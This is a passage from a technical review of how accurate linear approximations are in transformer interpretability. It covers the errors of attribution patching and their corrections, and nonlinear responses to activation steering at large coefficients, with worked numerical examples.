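|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.296 | 0.830 |
| 4 | 0.231 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 0.770 | 0.843 |

For a smooth path with many steps, the midpoint average has one sixteenth the leading error of the multi-step correction for the same amount of compute. Zhang and Wang nevertheless found that the multi-step correction tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and beat it on two, at ten backward passes each. The result may depend on where the gradients were taken, because points at one end of each step are much less accurate than midpoints. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) placed the points by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which suits smooth curves. Four such points were about as accurate as five second-order steps and took less than half the time.

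Integrated gradients also failed to converge on Pythia-410M, where its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. On factual completion with ten points, the error was 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M, close to the multi-step results. The full integral is exact, so when extra points don't reduce the error, curvature probably isn't the cause. The gradient might jump so sharply somewhere on the path that 35 points miss it, or the estimates and the reference measurements might describe slightly different patches. The GPT-2 and Llama results are good evidence that curvature causes most of the error on IOI in those models. Correction helped little on factual completion, so those results don't show what caused most of the error there.

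### The cost of a correction

Correcting the estimate for a single component with a Hessian-vector product takes more compute than measuring its effect exactly, because the correction needs a forward and two backward passes, while an exact patch needs only one forward pass. In Zhang, Zheng and Wang's timings for one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, five-step corrections for 256 neurons took 169 seconds on IOI prompts, while exact patches to all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds. On factual prompts, the exact patches took 53 seconds.

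Second-order corrections can save time only if many components share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe a single product Hδ for all the components together, from which they read off each component's part. But with every component in δ, the part for component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, with the sum over j ≠ i.

Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching component i alone. The other terms describe how the effect of patching i would change if the other components were patched too. Zhang and colleagues measured these interactions for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. For the median head, the square root of the summed squares of its interactions was 77 times its own curvature. A shared product could therefore give a very poor correction for a single head unless the interactions cancelled.

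One version of integrated gradients moves all the activations towards their patched values together, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass per interpolation point for the whole model. It has the same drawback, because it gives each component's share in the effect of a joint change, which can differ greatly from the component's effect when patched alone.

Running the patch is a better way to find one component's total effect, but a path-averaged Jacobian is more useful for dividing up a known effect. If d is the sum of several features' contributions to an MLP's input, multiplying the averaged Jacobian by each contribution gives parts that add up exactly to the true change in the output.

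### A neuron's own curvature and the curvature after it

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence is that when they tried to correct patches to neurons' pre-activations using only the curvature of the activation function, the errors rose above 750%, far higher than with no correction.

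This test is less decisive than it looks. Let z be the pre-activation, h = φ(z) the neuron's output and F(h) the metric as a function of that output. The chain rule gives

M″(z) = F′(h)φ″(z) + F″(h)φ′(z)².

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, multiplied by the downstream slope F′(h) to convert it into a change in the metric. The second is the downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang tested the correction ½φ″(z)δ², which omits the factor F′(h). If raising the neuron's output by 1 changes the metric by 0.05, this correction is 20 times too large even when the rest of the network is linear.

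The missing factor, F′(h), also weakens their other evidence. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. But F′(h) varies greatly between neurons, so the correlation could be low even if all the curvature came from the neurons themselves.

A better test is to patch neurons before and after their activation function. Both patches pass through the same later layers, but only the pre-activation patch also passes through the neuron's own GELU. Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. For single MLP neurons, most of the error therefore seems to come from the neuron's own activation function, which is the reverse of the general claim.

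The claim does hold for attention heads, because the experiments patched each head's output after its softmax. No nonlinearity remained within the head, so any error had to arise later in the model. Median errors for heads were between 4% and 8% in GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. For whole residual stream vectors, they were 42% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-410M, which agrees with Nanda's finding that the approximation works poorly for large activations.

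Even where the error is entirely downstream, MLP nonlinearity may still be the cause, because the downstream network contains more MLPs. The chain rule divides the second-order term among the later layers:

δᵀHδ = Σₗ gₗ·Hₗ[dₗ, dₗ] + (curvature of the final normalization and the metric).

Here dₗ is the first-order change that reaches layer l, Hₗ is the layer's Hessian, and gₗ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream just after the layer. So the expansion for a patch to a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 includes a term from the MLP in that layer and from every attention and MLP layer that follows. Zhang and Wang report only the total, so their results don't show how much comes from MLPs and how much from attention or normalization.

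Comparing the terms would answer the question for small patches. For larger ones, an experimenter could replace the later MLPs with their linear approximations and see how much of the error disappears. In the GPT-2 Large experiments, freezing the MLP outputs removed the activation plateaus. This suggests that MLPs matter a good deal, though those experiments measured a different effect.

### Why some first-order estimates are very accurate

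The results of Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, seem at first to contradict this picture. They copied the whole residual stream vector at one place from one prompt to another, the kind of patch that Nanda found hardest to predict. Across thirteen models, the first-order estimate of the patch's average effect had a median error of only 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

Three features of the setting explain most of this. The patch came after the last block, so only the final normalization and the output layer followed it. No MLP or attention layer took part. (A fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, also squashes its final logits with a tanh function, and the estimates were less accurate there.)

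The gradients also came from the midpoint of each patch, where the second-order error cancels. The comparison used averages over all the prompt pairs in a task, so an overestimate for one pair could offset an underestimate for another. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that the estimate for a single prompt is accurate.

In most of the tasks, each pair of prompts also appeared in reverse. Averaging the estimates for a pair and its reverse uses the gradients at both ends of the same path, which is the trapezoid rule for the path integral. This removes the second-order error even from ordinary attribution patching, which uses the gradient at the start. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the leading error of the midpoint estimate should be −½ times that of the trapezoid estimate. In the 882 cases where neither error was zero, the two errors had opposite signs in all but two, and the median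 ratio was −0.52.

The patch that changes the logit difference from −3 to 3 shows the same pattern. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the gradients at the two ends both give an estimate of 5.7 and the midpoint gradient gives 6.16, while the true change is 6. The errors are −0.30 and +0.16, again a ratio of −0.52. At a similarity of 0.5, they grow to −1.5 and +0.93, so even in this favourable setting the estimates are accurate only over a limited range.

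Their results inside the network bear more directly on MLPs. In six models with up to a billion parameters, they patched the residual stream at single positions in every second layer. The median ratio of the midpoint estimate to the true average effect was 1.01 to 1.03, depending on the model. The midpoint estimate was more accurate than the starting-point estimate at 79% to 86% of patched locations. These effects passed through later MLPs and attention layers, so midpoint gradients evidently stay accurate despite a good deal of nonlinearity.

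However, a median ratio near 1 can hide large errors in both directions, and these were still averages over prompts. Zhang and Wang's errors of 42% and 45% for stream vectors came from gradients at the start of the path, compared prompt by prompt, so both sets of results can be right. The midpoint estimates also save no computation when the aim is to measure one patch's effect, since each needs its own forward and backward pass.

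### Measuring the error on a sample

Errors don't always cancel when averaged. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors for many components often have the same sign on a given prompt. In about half of the prompt-layer pairs they studied in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors shared a sign. Averaging over prompts didn't remove the pattern for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where most of the errors in the average effects had the same sign.

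This makes the errors predictable from a few exact patches. Zhang and colleagues propose exactly patching 64 neurons, chosen to cover the range of estimated effects, and taking the median error. Their method adds this median to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron, then uses the remaining computing time for exact patches to the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches among a layer's 14,336 neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

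When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from only the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the result was worse than no shift in eight of nine settings. Those neurons aren't representative, so their errors are a poor guide to the errors of the others.

On the same neurons, the sampled correction also beat the derivative-based ones:

| Method, Gemma-2-9B on IOI | Error | Seconds per layer |
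|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Sampled correction, 256 exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches to all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Errors here are the summed absolute errors divided by the summed absolute effects. The derivative-based methods corrected only the neurons with the largest estimates, so much of their remaining error comes from the other 14,080 neurons, which they left unchanged. The sampled correction covers those neurons too, and it doesn't require information about where the curvature is.

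Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so researchers can measure a component's average error on some prompts and subtract it on others. This correction cut the error in average head effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The IOI correction relied on exact patches of heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of the rest.

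## Why steering with large coefficients leaves the linear range

Experimenters can make a steering change as large as they like by raising its coefficient, whereas in activation patching the two prompts determine the size of the change. Researchers usually raise the coefficient until the model's behaviour changes, and stop before its text becomes incoherent. They find both points by scoring the output, so the coefficient they choose doesn't depend directly on whether linear approximations of the MLPs are still accurate.

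### Coefficients in common units

In the three models that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the added vectors had relative sizes of 0.29 to 0.63 at the top of the main range. Their measured stream lengths also allow a rough conversion of coefficients from other work on the same models. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) added the directions of single sparse autoencoder features at coefficients up to 20, and recorded the smallest coefficient for each feature that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. The median was 5 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a stream length of about 35 in that model, so if the directions have length one, coefficients of 5 and 20 have relative sizes of about 0.14 and 0.57.

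For Gemma-2-2B, the same conversion gives implausibly small values. The median threshold at layer 20 was 3, which would be 0.004 of a stream of norm 772. A coefficient of 20 would be 0.026, yet Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs at that layer as degenerate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma-2-2B with coefficients up to 400. The two sets of coefficients are probably not in the same units, though a difference in layer could explain part of the gap.

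At the small end, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how strongly later layers amplify a random push of 1% of the stream's length. The table lists these push sizes and, in its last column, the error that normalization alone causes in the MLP's input when the push is perpendicular to the stream.

| Intervention | Relative size | Error from normalization alone |
|---|---|---|
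| Random push to test sensitivity | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Median refusal threshold, Llama-3.1-8B (estimated) | 0.14 | 7% |
| Top of main range, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 15% |
| Top of main range, Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 27% |
| Top of refusal sweep, Llama-3.1-8B (estimated) | 0.57 | 30% |
| Top of main range, Qwen3-1.7B, prompt tokens | 0.63 | 33% |
| Steering to a cosine similarity of 0.7 | 0.98 | 53% |
| Top of main range, Qwen3-1.7B, generated tokens | 1.19 | 66% |

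The clearest measurement of a small linear approximation error, about 5% for a whole layer, used changes that were probably a few percent of the size of the residual stream. Most of the steering changes in the table are five to fifty times larger.

Other published coefficients are hard to express as a fraction of activation length. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered with unit vectors and settled on coefficients of 2000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B. They attribute the difference to Qwen's smaller activations, but they don't report the activation lengths, and they set the factor of ten by hand, based on the coefficients at which outputs degraded.

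Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, kept coefficients at or below 0.4 in Llama 3.3 70B. Their vectors come from a regression and may not have length one, so the coefficient alone doesn't give the size of the change. They added a vector at every layer, and the residual stream carries each one into the layers that follow. Over 80 layers, added vectors of equal length would sum to 80 times the length of one if they all pointed the same way, and to about 9 times if they were all perpendicular to each other. A relative size calculated for one layer would therefore badly understate the total.

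### One steering vector through a block

Suppose steering adds a vector at right angles to the residual stream just before a normalized MLP. One GELU neuron has a pre-activation of −2 from the old stream, and would have a pre-activation of 3 if the stream pointed entirely along the push. At relative size c, its pre-activation is

z = (−2 + 3c) / √(1 + c²).

| Relative size c | Pre-activation | True output | Linear prediction | Relative error of the change |
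|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −0.046 | −0.046 | none |
| 0.1 | −1.69 | −0.077 | −0.071 | 18% |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.146 | −0.173 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.538 | −0.301 | 144% |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.723 | −0.557 | 129% |
| 10 | 2.79 | 2.779 | −2.602 | 191% |

At c = 0.1, the linear approximation's error comes from curvature. GELU's curvature accounts for about 85% of the second-order term, and the rest comes from normalization shrinking the original value of −2.

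Then the neuron switches on. Its output reaches a minimum of −0.170 at c = 0.40, returns to its starting value at c = 0.63 and keeps rising, while the linear prediction keeps falling. Beyond 0.63, the linear approximation therefore predicts a change of the wrong sign. The prediction is exact near c = 0.46, but only because the straight line happens to cross the true curve there. At c = 0.3 the error is 29%, so an accurate prediction at one coefficient doesn't guarantee accuracy at smaller ones.

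Above c = 1, the main effect is saturation. Raising c from 1 to 2 adds 1.08 to the pre-activation, but raising it from 2 to 10 adds only 1.00. As c grows, the pre-activation approaches 3 and the output approaches 2.996. Without normalization, the pre-activation at c = 10 would be 28.

The neuron's output rises by 0.583 at a steering coefficient of c = 1 and also rises, by 0.045, at c = −1, whereas a linear response would have changed sign. The output rises at c = −1 because steering moves the neuron's input past the dip in its activation function and into the flat region below it.

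Gated units go through the same stages. For example, suppose a SwiGLU unit's gate follows the path above, and its linear branch has value 1 for the original stream and 2 for a stream pointing entirely along the steering vector. The unit's output rises from −0.24 at c = 0 to 1.00 at c = 1, and approaches 5.72 as c grows. The linear approximation around c = 0 gives −0.99 at c = 1.

The block then adds the MLP's output to the stream, which still contains the whole push. Between c = 2 and c = 10 the push becomes five times as long, but the GELU neuron's output rises by only 1.06. At large coefficients, later layers receive mostly the push.

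### What a linear theory predicts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses this direct contribution in a simplified model with no layers after the steered vector. Each distinct context has its own freely chosen vector h, and the logits are Wh, where W is an output matrix. Concepts are separate sets of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector v is the average h of contexts that show the target concept minus the average h of contexts that don't.

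Steering changes the logits to W(h + αv), which is exactly linear in the coefficient. The probability of a token y becomes

p(y)e^(αM(y)) / Σ p(w)e^(αM(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. M(y), the token's log-odds, is its average log-probability in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the contexts without it. A token's probability rises with α as long as its log-odds are above the current average over all tokens. But steering raises that average too, so most tokens gain probability at first and later lose it.

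For example, suppose three tokens have log-odds of 0, 1 and 2:

| Coefficient | Unrelated token (0) | Loosely related token (1) | Closely related token (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

The middle token's probability peaks at a coefficient of about 2.25 and then falls, although all three logits change linearly. The theory also predicts that tokens outside the target concept peak in probability at smaller coefficients than tokens inside it, and that the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Near zero, cross-entropy should increase with the square of the coefficient α, at a rate set by the variance of the log-odds. Its slope at zero is zero because the theory assumes a perfectly trained model, so small changes can increase the loss only to second order.

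Non-monotonic and S-shaped responses to steering are thus no evidence of nonlinear layers. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities produces them by itself.

The paper tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to models with 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near a steering coefficient of zero in every model, and individual tokens usually showed the predicted peak. The S-shaped curve was less regular. In Gemma 3 1B, the measured presence of "evil" rose, dipped and rose again because the model judging the text counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise.

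Steering at the final layer made tokens with extreme log-odds dominate at large coefficients, as the theory predicted. Steering at intermediate layers generally did not. Only normalization and the output matrix come after the final layer, so the difference presumably comes from the attention and MLP layers in between, which the theory leaves out.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar assumption for real networks, treating the logits as linear in the coefficient and the second-order error as negligible for small coefficients. They compare a steering vector with the same vector plus a random perpendicular vector of length one, scaling both by coefficients up to 3, in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Classifiers found little difference in the generated text. But if the residual stream in Llama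 has a length of about 35, the added vector has a relative size of at most 0.09, and a random push of that size could have little effect in a nonlinear network too. The comparison also doesn't measure how well the linear approximation predicts either vector's effect.

### Two limits on the error

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from weight changes. They train one small adapter, a low-rank change to the model's weights, for each behaviour, and scale each adapter by a strength. The activation at a given layer then depends on the vector of strengths s. Its derivative with respect to s, averaged over prompts, gives one steering vector per behaviour. For a single prompt, the error of the first-order formula is at most

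½ Σᵢ max ‖Hᵢ‖ · ‖s‖²,

where Hᵢ is the second derivative of the activation's coordinate i with respect to the strengths. The maximum covers every point between zero and s.

This limit assumes that the activation is twice differentiable in s and that the largest curvature on the path is known. It is also loose because it sums over the coordinates. If all 4,096 coordinates had equal curvature, the square root of their summed squares would also be a valid limit and would be 64 times smaller. The limit covers only the layer where the vector is added, comparing the steered activation with the one the adapters would have produced there. It does not account for how later MLPs respond. Averaging over prompts introduces a second source of error, which Kunda and colleagues bound separately.

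They make the response closer to linear instead of keeping the coefficients small. While combining the adapters, they penalize the ratio of the second derivative to the first along randomly chosen combinations of strengths. If this ratio is q, the relative error at a total strength of s is about qs/2, so with a ratio of 0.2, a strength of 1 would give about 10% error. They report that this training makes the steering vectors more accurate.

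Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, bound a different error. They approximate the KL divergence that a push d causes in the next-token prediction by ½dᵀGd, with

G = JᵀFJ.

J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final layer, and F is the covariance of the output matrix's rows, weighted by the current token probabilities. The steering method uses the push that produces a given change in a concept with the least predicted divergence.

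Their validity radius keeps the error of this approximation below a fraction η of its value. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G in the subspace used, and let C be a constant such that the error is at most C‖d‖³ within some distance r₀. The approximation is at least ½m‖d‖², so the condition holds whenever

‖d‖ ≤ ηm/(2C),

as long as this is no larger than r₀. Both m and C must be known, and C covers the curvature of the softmax as well as that of the layers. Even a network with perfectly linear layers would therefore have a finite radius. The KL value is also more sensitive than the activations behind it: if the change in the final activation is 10% longer than predicted but points the same way, the divergence is about 21% larger.

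Using the smallest eigenvalue of G makes the radius very conservative. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue was 50 to 95 million times the smallest, depending on the layer. A push along the most sensitive direction makes the quadratic term larger than the formula's value by that factor, so the same cubic error is a far smaller fraction of it. The relative size of a push is also a limited guide to its effect, since two pushes of equal length can change the output by hugely different amounts.

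Wang and colleagues tested the radius on a synthetic softmax model in which they could compute the best direction exactly. They used three widths with 300 cases each:

| Configuration | Median step divided by validity radius | Cosine similarity to the exact best direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 |

The paper concludes that the direction remains useful far outside the radius for the KL value. The test supports this for the synthetic model, which is not a transformer and has no MLP neurons that could switch on. But the test didn't measure the error of the KL value at these steps, so the radius may be too small.

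In language models, Wang and colleagues take 30 steps instead of one long extrapolation and recompute derivatives along the way, much as the feedback method of Skifstad and colleagues corrects its push at each layer. For GPT-2 Small, they recompute the Jacobian at every step. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they keep the starting point's Jacobian in G but use a new backward pass to update the direction that raises the concept. They found that recomputing the full Jacobian took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, which they attribute to noise in their estimates. This result is only weak evidence that the Jacobian stays constant, because a noisy new estimate can be worse than a clean but outdated one.

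### Measured responses to stronger steering

The strength at which text breaks down varies with the model, the layer and the vector.

| Model and layer | Typical coefficient | At larger coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 of 46 | 2000 | Average effect of critical roles is largest at 2000; sweep ends at 5000 |
| Qwen 3 32B, layer 32 of 64 | 200 | Some vectors cause repetitive text at 500 |
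| Llama 3.3 70B, all layers | Up to 0.4 | Gibberish above 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 of 26 | 3 (median) | About 24% of outputs in the whole sweep degenerate |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 of 26 | Not measurable | Degenerate text disrupts most of the sweep |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 of 42 | 5 (median) | 46% of features miss the refusal threshold even at 20 |

Khan and colleagues counted an output as degenerate if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or had a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached the refusal threshold, 87 of them at coefficients of 2, 3 or 5 and one at 10. The coefficients 10 and 20 are two of the nine values in the sweep, or 22%, so a discard rate of 24% would be consistent with most outputs above 5 being degenerate. If so, the usable range of coefficients ends soon after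 the steering effect appears.

Kelkar and colleagues steered with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and measured how much the models preferred answers that agreed with the user. They computed this preference as the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. This equals a difference between two logits, so if the network were linear, it would change linearly and reversing a vector would reverse its effect.

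Tests with ten random vectors show that both models responded nonlinearly at the coefficients chosen for steering. In a linear network, flipping a vector's sign flips the sign of its effect, so the two effects average to zero. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the random vectors reduced agreement with both signs, changing the measure by an average of −0.76 at a coefficient of +200 and −1.10 at −200. The mean of these, −0.93, is the part of the average response that doesn't depend on the sign, and it is about half as large as the whole effect of the Skeptic vector, −1.82. In Gemma 2 27B, the two averages were −0.15 and −0.22, so the sign-independent part was about −0.19. Little can be inferred from these averages about the size of the linear effects, which largely cancel across random vectors.

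Part of this could be dilution, in which a push perpendicular to the stream shrinks the original logits at the final normalization. Without steering, the preference for agreement was 3.00 in Qwen and 1.01 in Gemma, so random pushes of either sign reduced it by about 31% and 18%. For dilution alone to cause these reductions, the push would have to be about 1.05 times as long as the stream in Qwen and 0.7 times as long in Gemma just before the output layer. Since the stream usually grows with depth, the push would have to be even longer relative to the stream at the middle layer where it enters, unless later layers amplified it. Nonlinear responses in those later layers probably contribute.

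Saturation may explain another of Wang and colleagues' results. They steered verbs towards a different form, such as "runs" instead of "run", and set targets for the new form's share of the probability. For comparison, they also tested fixed steering vectors at a range of magnitudes. One standard method, which uses the average difference between contrasting activations, reached 67% of the targets from layer 3 of GPT-2 Small and all of them from layer 9. In Llama-3-8B it reached 56% from layer 8 and 87% from layer 24. If the logits responded linearly, a vector that favoured every new form over every old one would reach any target at a large enough coefficient. Steering from an early layer passes through more nonlinear layers, so the larger shortfall there is consistent with a response that levels off. A poorly chosen direction could also cause a shortfall, however. In Qwen3-8B, the same method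 reached only about half of the targets at every depth tested.

### Broken text and broken linearity

The three-token example shows how text can break down while every logit stays linear in α: a few tokens take over.

In a real transformer, the direct path has the same effect. If a perpendicular push of relative size c reaches the final RMSNorm, the logits are exactly

(logits from the old stream + c × logits from the push direction) / √(1 + c²).

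The division flattens the probabilities but cannot change which token ranks first. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and gains of 1, a push aligned with a token's output weights raises that token's logit by up to 64c if the weight vector has length one. At c = 0.1 this is 6.4, enough to rank the token first wherever it trailed by less than that. The model could repeat one word at most positions even though normalization caused an error of only 5% in the input to a late MLP. The same push has less direct effect from an earlier layer, because it becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows, and later layers may counteract it.

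Small risks also add up during generation. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of derailing a passage, about 95% of 300-token passages will derail.

Billa's results show that the direct path can matter. He projected steering vectors through the output matrix and compared the target token's resulting score with how much steering changed the token's probability. The rank correlation across concepts was 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with factual concepts had almost no effect at the middle layer, even though a small trained network could decode the answers there. Steering worked in late layers, where the output matrix could decode the answers directly. The correlation doesn't measure the direct path's share of the effect, and vectors that align with the output matrix may also work well through the remaining MLPs.

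Steering can also succeed because the linear prediction fails. In the sweep, a push of c = 1 raises the GELU neuron's output by 0.583, while the Jacobian predicts a fall of 0.256. If that neuron writes towards the target concept, a researcher who used the derivative to screen vectors would reject one that works. In the personality experiments of Frising and Balcells, stronger steering changed Llama's choices between statements in steps of unequal size. Switching neurons might produce these steps, but a forced choice turns even a smooth linear change into steps.

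Steering results also depend on how the text is scored. The judge in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* counted a concept as present if the text contained any related word, even if the text made no sense, so a string of happy words would count as successful steering towards joy. Khan and colleagues' filter would discard much of the nonsensical text that this judge accepts.

Weak or erratic steering at moderate coefficients also doesn't show where the linear range ends. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector's direction. He concludes that unreliable vectors fail because a single straight direction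 doesn't capture the behaviour. This kind of nonlinearity is in how the model represents a behaviour, and it would make such a vector unreliable even if every MLP were exactly linear.

### Activations unlike any seen in training

A common explanation for why steering breaks down at high strength is that it moves activations outside the range they had in training. Later layers were not trained on such inputs, so their outputs could be almost anything.

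Some evidence supports this. GPT-2's predictions were more stable around real activations than around random ones. Wang and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies, one by Wurgaft and colleagues and one by Raval and colleagues, that fitted curved surfaces to recorded activations and steered along them. Wang and colleagues take the results as confirmation that steering in a straight line is wrong. A straight path can leave a curved surface even when both of its ends are near the surface.

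Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen a random push with a coefficient of 2000, ten times the one they had chosen for steering, and all 16 answers became repetitive. Through the direct path, a random vector does not strongly favour any token and mostly flattens the probabilities, so sampling should produce scattered words. The repetition suggests that the later layers responded to the push in some systematic way, unless the model always picked the most likely token.

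Other results are harder to explain this way. At a coefficient of 200, the eleven models in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gave high probability to words such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" when steered towards joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" when steered towards mathematics. These are the kind of tokens the direct path would favour, not arbitrary output.

In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, making strongly steered vectors longer lowered perplexity, even though it made their length less typical. This is a second counterexample to the idea that distance from ordinary activations is the main problem.

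Researchers can also reduce some of the damage by choosing a different steering direction. Wang and colleagues' method avoids directions to which the output is sensitive, but does nothing to keep activations close to ordinary ones. They compared it with an otherwise identical method that ignored G. For the same change in the target concept, ignoring G increased the divergence on unrelated tokens by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, and by 1.8 and 2.5 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The advantage of using G had nearly disappeared by about three quarters of the way through the two larger models.

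A linear prediction can fail even without unusual activations. In the GELU sweep, the prediction starts to have the wrong sign at c = 0.63, where the pre-activation is −0.1, an ordinary value. Patching replaces whole vectors with activations that the model itself produced on another prompt, yet Zhang and Wang's first-order estimates for residual stream patches had large errors.
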